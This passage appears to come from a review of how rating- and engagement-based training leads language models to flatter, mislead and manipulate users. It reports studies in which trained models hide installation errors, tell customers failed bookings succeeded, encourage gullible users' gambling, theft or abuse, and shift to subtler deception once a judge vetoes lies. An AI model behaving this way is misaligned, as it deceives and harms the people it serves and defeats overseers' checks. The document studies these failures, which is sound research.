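The passport example has ties, but the odds can still be calculated directly. The user receives a correction only if all N answers are corrections, so the chance of agreement is 1 − 0.7^N. That is 51 per cent with two answers, 76 per cent with four and more than 99 per cent with sixteen. The size of the reward gap makes no difference, because selection depends only on which answer ranks first. The percentages would be the same if agreement scored 0.51 and correction 0.5. A KL penalty of ordinary strength would make such a tiny gap almost harmless.

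### From raters' choices to the reward model

Optimisation can enlarge a bias in the reward but does not create one. Shapira and colleagues trace the bias back to the raters by looking at comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average over pairs. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry assumption and the reward model has unlimited data, this average equals the mean reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones. In the passport example, the logarithm of 1.65 is about 0.5, which matches the gap assumed there.

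Because the average is over log-odds, counting wins can mislead. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are plausible, and raters prefer them to the correction 60 per cent of the time. The remaining tenth are absurd and win only 1 per cent of the time. Agreement then wins 54 per cent of all comparisons, but the average log-odds is about −0.09 because the absurd answers lose so heavily. Very weak optimisation would therefore reduce agreement slightly. At strength 2, however, agreement rises from 30 per cent to about 46, because training has almost eliminated the absurd answers and made the plausible false ones more common. A developer who looked only at mean rewards would have expected agreement to fall.

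If real preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry assumption, the reward model makes errors even with unlimited data. Shapira and colleagues prove that a large enough bias among raters still carries over to the reward. For example, if all preference probabilities lie between 10 and 90 per cent and the reward model's predictions are off by two percentage points on average, an average log-odds above 0.22 in favour of agreement is enough, which corresponds to raters choosing agreement about 56 per cent of the time.

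Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, even when they know the user is wrong. Or they might share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this second cause is strongest when users rate answers to their own prompts. Neither cause requires raters to lean towards one side of a debate. They may reward answers that support a tax when the user supports it and answers that criticise the tax when the user opposes it, so collecting equal numbers of prompts from both sides doesn't remove the bias towards agreement.

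### Measuring the tilt in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from a set of sycophancy tests to find out how often real reward models favour agreement. Many came from TriviaQA and from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Some prompts included a tentative wrong guess, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. Others challenged the model's first answer by asking whether it was sure.

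For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. On 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score. This share was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

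The researchers then tested whether this tilt predicted behaviour by applying best-of-N selection to a separate model based on Llama 3. As N increased, the model became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the rest. The model was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before it.

These experiments support the predicted direction of the effect but don't reliably measure its size. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so they may differ in warmth or length as well as in agreement, and the experiments did not control for that. Some prompts also fit the definition poorly. One is a question about the model's favourite colour that suggests blue, which is hard to call a false belief. The reward models had mostly learned to reward accuracy and favoured correction on most prompts, but the exceptions were common enough to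 matter.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. They look for the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF policy, in KL divergence, among those that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference model does. The solution is to subtract a fixed amount λ from the reward of every agreeing answer to a prompt that contains a false belief. At strength s, this multiplies the factor for agreement by e^(−sλ). If m₁ is the average factor among agreeing answers and m₀ the average among corrections, agreement returns to its starting rate when e^(−sλ)m₁ = m₀. The penalty is therefore

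$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the passport example, the penalty is half the logarithm of 7.39/2.72, or 0.5. Agreement then scores 0.5, the same as correction, and its share returns to 30 per cent. The penalty equals the reward gap here only because all answers of one kind score alike. With the charming and clumsy answers, the average gap is still 0.5, but the penalty has to be about 1.16. In both cases, the penalty doesn't change the relative odds RLHF produced among agreeing answers or among corrections, so the model keeps whatever else it learned about writing good answers.

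The correction prevents an increase but does not reduce the 30 per cent that was already there. It also needs a program to recognise false beliefs and detect agreement during training. Agreement is easy to miss when a model expresses it through emphasis or omission, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector does not detect. A separate coefficient for each prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest one shared penalty. They did not test it themselves, but they point to a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

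### Raters who see only part of the work

A rater who doesn't favour flattery can still reward the wrong answer because they lack information. The booking assistant's customer sees the message that reports a confirmed room, but not the failed request behind it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF under this kind of partial observability. In its model, the rater sees some evidence, forms a belief about what happened, and scores the agent by the average value of the possibilities.

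Let J(π) be the true average value of a policy's work and J_obs(π) its average value as it looks to the rater. RLHF maximises J_obs. The rater's mistakes account for the difference between them:

$$J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=E^{+}(\pi)-E^{-}(\pi)$$

E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the work, counting zero when there is no overestimate, and E⁻ is the average underestimate. If no policy both looks best and is best, the one that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the one that is best. Its J_obs − J is therefore larger, so its E⁺ must be higher, its E⁻ lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation deceptive inflation. They call the reduction in underestimation overjustification, because the agent sacrifices real value to make its good work visible. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. *Mitigating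 Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality, in which a worse policy that looks best must gain at least as much from evaluation error as it loses in real value.

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs software and a rater reads the log. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the installation then fails, the log is blank, as it would be if the agent had never tried. Suppose, with invented values, that success is worth 4, not trying 0, a failure with a visible error −2, and a hidden failure −5, because the user finds out later. If half of all attempts succeed, an attempt is worth 1 on average when errors are visible and −0.5 when they are hidden. But if the rater thinks that only one blank log in five conceals a failure, the rater values a blank log at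 −1 on average, and an attempt with hidden errors appears to be worth 1.5. RLHF would therefore teach the agent to hide errors. With these values, hiding errors looks better than showing them whenever the rater thinks that fewer than 40 per cent of blank logs conceal a failure.

Making raters more suspicious stops the hiding but can cause overjustification. In a second example, a successful installation normally prints nothing, and a distrustful rater takes this to mean that the agent skipped the step. The agent then learns to produce a long, detailed log that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

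Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the policy straight from comparisons without a reward model, learns from the same mistaken judgements. Knowing the agent better would help raters. A rater who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its effects would recognise that every blank log from an agent that always suppresses errors means failure. On average, the agent's behaviour would then look as good as it really was. Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic, and the policy also keeps changing during training.

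### Interpreting feedback by what the rater believed

If developers know what raters believe, they can in principle correct for the raters' mistakes. In 2017, for example, people training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because on video it appeared to be holding it. A developer who knew about the illusion could treat that approval as praise for grasping rather than for hovering.

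Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four versions of the installation examples. Ordinary RLHF did not find the best policy in any of them. A version that took the raters' beliefs into account found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the remaining case, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so no number of comparisons could reveal that the rater would value the two outcomes differently.

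Writing down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events is feasible only in such small examples. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) therefore describe beliefs through a smaller set of features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball. They prove when feedback about those features is enough to recover what the person values, and suggest using large AI models to estimate the beliefs. The work is theoretical, and the approach would depend on the accuracy of those estimates.

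Li and colleagues instead supply the missing information by training a second model to search the agent's full record for deception. A fixed verifier checks each suspected deception before the agent loses reward for it. On small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, this method reduced deception in a role-playing task more than the best competing method did.

Even raters who saw the full record could misjudge how an answer would affect them once they acted on it. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this error from the problem of hidden information.

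### An experiment with evaluators short of time

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was for a while the main experimental evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The study used two language models of about 7 billion parameters, which was small even then. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve assigned problems.

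The researchers trained the story model against one of two reward models. The first learned from human judgements of similar arguments, and the second from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. For programming, they imitated hurried human checking by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

People then judged the model's answers to 250 questions for each task, from before and after RLHF. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each story question, although the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

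| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from judged arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

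The models were hardly more accurate after RLHF, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. In the first setting, evaluators did worse than a coin toss. The students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF and ran slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. The story model got better at inventing evidence and at defending a wrong answer consistently. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests people thought of. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

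Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the software cut each story off after 482 tokens. In 86 to 88 per cent of cases, GPT-4o judged that the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, and none of the story. When a model cannot find the right answer and the reward model cannot check it, the model can improve its score only by sounding convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

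Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They also switched to a newer language model that could read long texts, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the limited information as deliberate, but their paper had not mentioned it.

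The criticism undermines only part of the original result. Chandna and colleagues retested one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problems, a less severe fault that may explain less of the effect. Real people did accept more wrong answers from those models. But the experiment is poor evidence about competent RLHF, and its figures probably overstate the danger of competent RLHF. It is better understood as an extreme case of the partial observability that Lang and colleagues describe. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that it has happened in deployed products trained on users' feedback, as with the GPT-4o update.

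### When the effect is small

The corrected experiment shows a case where RLHF doesn't teach a model to mislead. The model could find the right answer, the reward model had the text needed to check it, and honest answers became the easiest way to raise the score. Automatic tests can likewise make correct code the easiest way to raise the score, if they cover more than the two easiest cases.

Amplification also depends on how consistently the reference model already agrees or disagrees with users. In the covariance formula, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the starting rate of agreement. This product is largest when the model agrees half the time and close to zero when it almost always or almost never agrees. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect practically disappears when a model is confident in what it knows, whatever the user believes. Confidence on neutral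 questions is not enough, because a model may answer them correctly every time and still give way once the user suggests something else. A model that almost always agrees would also change little, but only because it has little room to get worse.

A model that almost always rejects a false belief before training is only partly protected. With the rewards and optimisation strength of the passport example, an initial agreement rate of 1 per cent rises to 2.7 per cent. Over a million such conversations, that means about 27,000 false confirmations instead of 10,000. If the optimisation strength were 20, agreement would climb from 0.1 per cent to about 96 per cent.

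## Experiments that use users' ratings as the reward

A model rewarded by anonymous raters mostly learns to exploit mistakes that many raters share, but one rewarded by its users can also learn which users make which mistakes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether models would learn to find and exploit such differences. They used simulated users to train Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion, all small and dated by 2026 standards.

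### The training loop

The Llama model had already gone through safety training, and at the start it gave acceptable answers in nearly every case. The researchers then repeated four steps:

1. The current model converses with simulated users, each with a new opening message.
2. Another language model takes the user's point of view and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations become thumbs-up examples, and the worst-rated sixteenth become thumbs-down examples. The rest play no part.
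4. Training makes the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely, and the updated model returns to step 1.

The training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), learns from separate good and bad examples instead of the paired comparisons used in standard RLHF. A simpler method that only imitated the best conversations gave similar results more slowly, so the harm probably isn't specific to KTO. The horizon was only one or two replies.

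### What the model learned in four settings

In the therapy setting, users describe a temptation such as gambling, theft or violence, and gameable users give high ratings to replies that support it. One user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, is thinking of selling the pharmacy's medicine to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. Her employer would bear the loss but does not rate the reply.

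In the booking setting, the model tries to reserve a table, ticket or room, and the booking system returns an error that the customer can't see. The model learned to tell the customer that the booking had succeeded, to act as if it had never tried to book, or to suggest that the customer might not want to go after all.

In the advice setting, users are unsure whether to do something risky. In one example, a transplant patient asks about skipping a dose of anti-rejection medicine, and the trained model suggests taking a little break. Users who take the risk then report enjoying it, which can raise their later ratings.

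In the political setting, each user holds one of four ideologies and asks leading questions. The model learned to agree with even the most extreme views. For example, it praised Stalin to a user who suggested that political change sometimes needs violence.

The conference version of the paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), gives the average ratings before and after training when every user is gameable:

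| Setting | Average rating before training | Average rating after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Advice on risky acts | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Politics | 6.8 | 9.6 |

These figures measure approval, not how much harm each model did. In the advice setting, for example, ratings rose only a little, but users became much more likely to take the risk.

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training, although KTO includes no mechanism for planning manipulation. Each round strengthened whichever random variations users had rated best, as Turner's account describes.

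The set-up made some of this easy. The researchers told the booking model that customers could not see error messages and would not learn of an error unless the model mentioned it. They told the rating model that the user doesn't like errors. The booking system also failed every time, and people who took risks always enjoyed them, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. But the booking model's instructions forbade it to give ticket details without a successful request, and training on ratings taught it to break that rule.

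Some habits spread to settings the models had not been trained on. The model trained only on risky advice also lied consistently about bookings, and its average rating there was 7.7, compared with 2.9 for the original model. The therapy model's rating on political questions was 9.6, matching the model trained on those questions. However, the booking model did slightly worse than the original with gameable therapy users.

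### Singling out 2 per cent of users

Not every therapy user wants encouragement to relapse, so Williams and colleagues mixed gameable users, who rated such encouragement highly, with users who gave high ratings for being told to stop. Before each conversation, the model received notes about the user, much like a commercial chatbot's memory feature. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

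Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest proper advice. The researchers demonstrated this with two versions of a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife, whose notes differed only in his character traits. The model advised the independent version to look for the causes of his anger, but told the gullible version that his staff and family were weak and that he should yell at them more often.

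The average ratings show both the targeting and its limits:

| Therapy model | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained with only gameable users | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2 per cent gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

Both groups rated the model trained on the mixed population higher than the original model. However, its ratings from gameable users rose only about half as much as those of the model trained on them alone. In a post about the work, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers report that the amount of harm to gameable users hardly depended on their share of the population. The ratings, however, suggest that the model exploited these users less fully when they were a small group.

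A developer watching average satisfaction would have little chance of noticing, because the extra 2.2 points from 2 per cent of users add only 0.04 of a point to the overall average. Training could still pick up this small gain, probably because it used only the highest and lowest ratings. Gameable users gave the original model much lower ratings than other users did, so sound advice to them would often have been among the thumbs-down examples.

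The researchers also argue that the number of gameable examples may matter more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5 per cent of its training text. A large service could therefore collect enough examples from a very small minority of users. If one reply in a thousand receives a rating, as with the hearts in Meta's assistant, and 2 per cent of ratings come from gameable users, a million replies yield about 20 such ratings and a billion yield about 20,000.

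### Why anonymous raters are harder to target

A model usually has no information about whether a particular paid rater is lonely, gullible or fond of gambling, so it has to choose answers that do well with raters on average. A deployed chatbot, however, may have weeks of conversation to draw on with the user who will rate its next reply.

The therapy ratings show how much a model gains by knowing which users are gameable. If 2 per cent of users were gameable and the model had to treat everyone alike, encouraging everyone would earn an average rating of 1.56, whereas the original model's advice would earn 6.74. Encouragement would earn more only if over 55 per cent of users were gameable. A model that can tell users apart can encourage the few who reward it without lowering its ratings from the others.

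By the same figures, a model that is unsure about a user earns more reward from encouragement only when the chance that the user is gameable is above 55 per cent. If 2 per cent of users are gameable, a clue would have to be about 61 times as common among them as among other users to raise the chance that high. If half of all users are gameable, a clue 1.25 times as common is enough.

In a set of follow-up experiments, half the users were gameable. In one, the notes revealed only a user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target gullible users. In another, the model had no notes but still learned to target gameable users from plain differences in their opening messages. When the differences were subtle, it had difficulty telling the groups apart after one message but did better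 after two. In the last experiment, both groups opened with identical messages, so only their next reply could distinguish them. The model then behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and in 20 per cent of those with others.

These experiments show that a model can target gullible users without their being labelled "gullible", but not that weak clues would be enough to target a 2 per cent minority. With weak clues, a model may also harm people outside the targeted group by mistake, as the 20 per cent figure shows.

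Paid raters lose some of their protection if they talk to the model before rating it, because their messages reveal something about them. They also share weaknesses with everyone else, which a model can exploit without knowing who it is talking to. The booking model, for example, did not have to identify particular customers, because none of them could see the error.

### Safety data and vetoes

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by adding examples from two public collections of safety data to every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the mix. A model can learn from general examples to refuse dangerous requests and still encourage the one kind of user it is consistently rewarded for encouraging.

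Their more promising remedy was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, veto any conversation selected for training that it classified as harmful. The researchers tried versions that based the veto on a plain instruction, a long list of principles or a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as thumbs-down examples. Vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and none solved the problem.

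In the booking setting, the veto changed the kind of manipulation. One customer wanted a pass for a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. The model trained on ratings alone invented ticket details after its request failed. The model trained with a veto did not mention any error. It said subtitles can be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film or a trailer.

Even with a judge vetoing lies, customers disliked hearing about errors, so a model that admitted one received a poor rating. Lies earned good ratings, but the judge usually vetoed them. Casting doubt on the trip also earned good ratings, and training strengthened it because it often got past the judge. This happened even though the judge could see the failed request and had instructions that named hiding an error as an example of deception.

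The new behaviour may be harder for customers to discover. Someone with a false booking will find out at the door, but someone who loses interest in the festival may never learn that the ticket system was down. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, Carroll compares the problem to whack-a-mole. When developers remove one form of manipulation, another appears because the incentive is still there.

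In therapy and politics, the veto failed for a different reason. The judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model became harmful anyway. The researchers suspect that it extrapolated from differences among the remaining examples. Suppose one permitted reply warns a smoker about cancer and another only promises not to judge. If users consistently prefer the second, training moves the model away from warnings and may eventually lead it to encourage smoking. One model trained with a veto told a truck driver that smoking was necessary for his job. If this explanation is right, removing every harmful example would not be enough, and developers would also have to check which kinds of harmless replies users rate higher.

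### Why ordinary tests missed the harm

The researchers gave the trained models two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. The first sycophancy test, a quiz, measures how much a user's hint shifts the accuracy of the model's answers. The second measures how much the model's feedback on a poem, argument or solution changes when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. The toxicity score is the chance that at least one of 25 completions of a sentence is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

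| Model | Quiz sycophancy | Feedback sycophancy | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2 per cent gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

In tests, the model that targeted 2 per cent of users looked slightly safer than the original. The test questions didn't include notes about a gullible user, so nothing in them prompted it to behave differently. In the discussion under their post, the researchers guessed that adding such notes would reveal much more sycophancy and toxicity. They expected that testing with every user's stored notes would be affordable but would still miss some harm.

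Missing notes can't explain why the booking model's scores were identical to the original model's, because the booking model deceived customers in general. Quizzes, poems and unfinished sentences don't test whether it will report a failed booking. The therapy model with added safety data is the most worrying case, because its scores improved greatly while it continued to give harmful advice.

Williams and colleagues also asked a therapy model to write out its reasoning before replying, which it had never done in training. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme test, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain a man would die if he took methamphetamine, and only one of 20 replies advised him against it. In rare cases the reasoning mentioned exploiting the user's weaknesses. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached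 its answer, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the model intended to manipulate anyone. But a developer searching the reasoning for openly hostile plans would have missed most of the harm.

### What simulated users can establish

One objection is that the researchers designed their simulated users to reward harmful encouragement. For example, they told the rating model that a gameable user with a spending problem wanted the chatbot to approve of overspending. Such users rewarded encouragement every time, but real people are less consistent. Someone who relapses after a chatbot's encouragement may blame the chatbot, and most people never rate a response.

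Williams and colleagues reply that their result depends on only some real users behaving this way. Users share raters' weaknesses, such as liking to be agreed with, and some may even reward harmful behaviour on purpose. The researchers judged an experiment with real people too costly and ethically difficult, since it would mean repeatedly deploying models that might encourage addiction or violence.

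This reply is convincing about what training can do when such feedback exists, but it doesn't establish how common such feedback is or whether training could detect its signal in noisy real ratings. The researchers also cite the study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people, but Chandna and colleagues later found faults in its training code, which makes this evidence weaker than it seemed in 2024. The withdrawn GPT-4o update is better evidence that real users' ratings can make a model more flattering, though not that it learned to single out a vulnerable minority.

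The experiment also does not show how bad the problem becomes over longer periods. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm did not increase much. They attribute this to the weakness of their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

### Newer models and vulnerable customers

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether 15 models, including recent ones from OpenAI and Google, would use a customer's vulnerability to pursue a hidden sales goal. They put the goal in the instructions that a company writes for its customer assistant, and did not train the models on ratings.

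In one case, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. When the model was given no goal, it recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When the airline instructed it to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

The researchers wrote 540 everyday choices between two options. They first found the option each model preferred and then made the other one the company's goal. Customers disclosed distress, shortage of money, lack of knowledge or having nobody to ask. Matched customers disclosed the opposite, for example that money was no issue. If e is the share of replies that use the disclosure to push the goal, the targeting effect is

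$$\tau=(e_{\text{goal, vulnerable}}-e_{\text{no goal, vulnerable}})-(e_{\text{goal, matched}}-e_{\text{no goal, matched}})$$

If the goal raises this share from 2 to 20 per cent for customers short of money and from 1 to 9 per cent for matched customers with plenty, the effect is 18 minus 8, or 10 percentage points. Subtracting the matched group's increase removes pressure that the model would apply to anyone.

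Fourteen of the 15 models followed the company's goal, and 12 used customers' distress or lack of money to support it. Across nine open-weight models, the targeting effect was 6.7 points for distress and 10.4 for lack of money. These effects rose to 11.6 and 15.8 when the models were also offered 100 points for success and told to consider what the customer wanted and feared. Customers with little knowledge fared slightly better than their matched group, and having nobody to ask made no difference.

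Newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's goal in at most 2.1 per cent of replies, whatever its instructions. GPT-5.4-mini often pushed the goal but was less likely to exploit customers who were short of money than other customers. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest Google model in the test, had effects of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 points for shortage of money.

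These results show that many current models can recognise a disclosed vulnerability and use it as soon as they have a reason to. Here the reason was a goal set by the company, so the results don't show that training on ratings caused the behaviour, though such training could also supply a reason. The test examined single replies to invented customers, so it didn't measure whether anyone followed the advice. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and others with real participants, in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. The odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful. This is further reason to doubt that real users would reliably give manipulation low ratings.

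The study also tested whether other language models could detect exploitation from the conversation alone. Small models trained for the task distinguished exploitative sales pressure from ordinary sales talk with 79 per cent accuracy when given only the reply, and 83 per cent when also given the customer's message, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. General-purpose models without special training averaged at most 62 per cent, which may help explain why the GPT-4o-mini veto let so much through. The trained detectors were about as accurate on replies from new models, but noticeably less accurate on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training.

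They could still recognise exploitation when the company told its assistant to hide the goal. It was much harder to work out whether a company's instructions had caused the sales pressure. Detectors trained only on open sales goals did little better than chance on such replies from commercial models, though training on several styles of instruction helped considerably.

The detectors made more mistakes with vulnerable customers. For the openly available models, they missed 15 to 29 per cent of exploitative replies to these customers, depending on the vulnerability, against 8 to 16 per cent for the matched customers. This may be because comforting a distressed person and exploiting their distress use many of the same words. Jiang and colleagues did not train a model against their detectors. If a developer used a detector to veto replies, the exploitative ones it missed would remain in the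 training data, and good ratings would reinforce them.

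## Reward read from clicks, time spent and return visits

Few users rate replies, but companies automatically log whether users stay or leave. They can therefore base a reward on the behaviour of millions of people without asking for their opinions. However, satisfied and frustrated users can behave alike, a problem already seen in Meta's ten-minute measure.

### From a logged action to a reward

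A company first logs an action, such as whether a customer sends another message within ten minutes. It then trains a model to predict that action from the conversation and the assistant's latest reply. Finally, it either trains the assistant to write replies with high predicted scores or uses the scores to choose among several candidate replies. The predictor replaces the reward model used in RLHF, and its labels come from the log instead of from raters.

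Nie and colleagues built predictors of this kind for Meta's AI characters. As with a reward model, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to what the user did, and it does not depend on why the user did it.

Suppose customers ask an AI agent for a room in Lisbon. If the agent confirms the booking and gives the address, 20 per cent of them write again. If it says there is a surprising fact about the hotel and asks whether they would like to hear it, 70 per cent write again. A reward for getting customers to write again would favour the second reply, although the first one finished the job.

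Social media feeds work in much the same way, with posts in place of replies. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe the system in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Most social media revenue comes from advertising, as ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) explains, so platforms earn more when people stay longer and click on more adverts. Unlike a feed, which can only choose among existing posts, a chatbot can write whatever reply has the highest predicted value.

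### Return visits at Pinterest

A return visit seems a better sign of value than a click, because the person has had time to think. But return visits are hard to train on, because most recommendations have no visible effect on whether someone comes back, and the visit may come days later. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, a service for finding and saving images, looked for earlier signals to use instead.

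Researchers studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4 per cent became regular users, active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers trained a model to predict this change from one day's behaviour. Given one person who became a regular user and one who did not, the model would rate the first as more likely to become one 65 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

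People who clicked on more images were more likely to use Pinterest regularly later, but this relationship reversed once the researchers allowed for how many images each person had seen. Someone who usually clicks on 10 of 100 images might one day click on 15 of 300, which is more clicks but half the rate. Saving images and following a chain of related ones were still associated with later regular use after this correction. The median gap before the next visit was about 2.2 hours shorter after sessions of more than five minutes than after shorter ones, but this may be because people who already like Pinterest stay longer and return sooner.

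Pinterest built rewards from the deeper actions, and live tests showed gains in engagement and return visits. But these tests only check one kind of behaviour against another. Someone who finds a kitchen design in one visit and has no need to return counts as a failure, while someone who keeps scrolling instead of sleeping may count as a success.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

Meta offers AI characters for entertainment and social conversation on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues produced 15 versions from the language model Llama 3.1, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight afterwards. They tested each of the eight later versions for seven days, typically by giving it to a random tenth of users and comparing them with a similar group who kept the current version.

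The two main measures in the tests were engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the average share of the test period's days on which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all. Depth can rise when less active users leave. If nine users send 10 messages each and a tenth user sends 110, the average is 20. If five of the lighter users leave, the average rises to 30, although nobody has sent more. Breadth would fall in that case, which is a good reason to report both.

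The table also shows how often the reward model scored the new version's answers higher than the previous version's, on prompts from users and from Meta's internal testers.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
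| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements on both measures. In their figures, though, breadth fell slightly in version 8, well within the margin of error, and only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 had statistically significant gains on both. Some of those gains were large, with depth up by nearly a fifth in two versions.

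Some of the increase probably came from a better product. Image generation, for instance, accounted for almost all of version 9's gain in breadth. But averages cannot show whose behaviour changed. A 10 per cent rise in depth could mean that everyone sent a tenth more messages, or that 2 per cent of users, starting from an average level, sent six times as many. The team tracked refusals, tone, formatting and how well characters followed instructions, but reported no measure of loneliness, dependence or wellbeing. A week is too short to show whether people would later tire of a character or find it hard to stop.

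### Why Meta kept user signals out of direct training

The predictors of continued conversation and thumbs-up largely agreed with the reward model trained on paid annotators' choices, but Nie and colleagues concluded that four biases made the predictors unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning.

Feedback often arrives late. Users react to the concrete answer at the end and rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even one that led to a good answer. The predictor therefore scores long answers higher than questions. A booking assistant trained on those scores would learn to guess the travel dates instead of asking for them.

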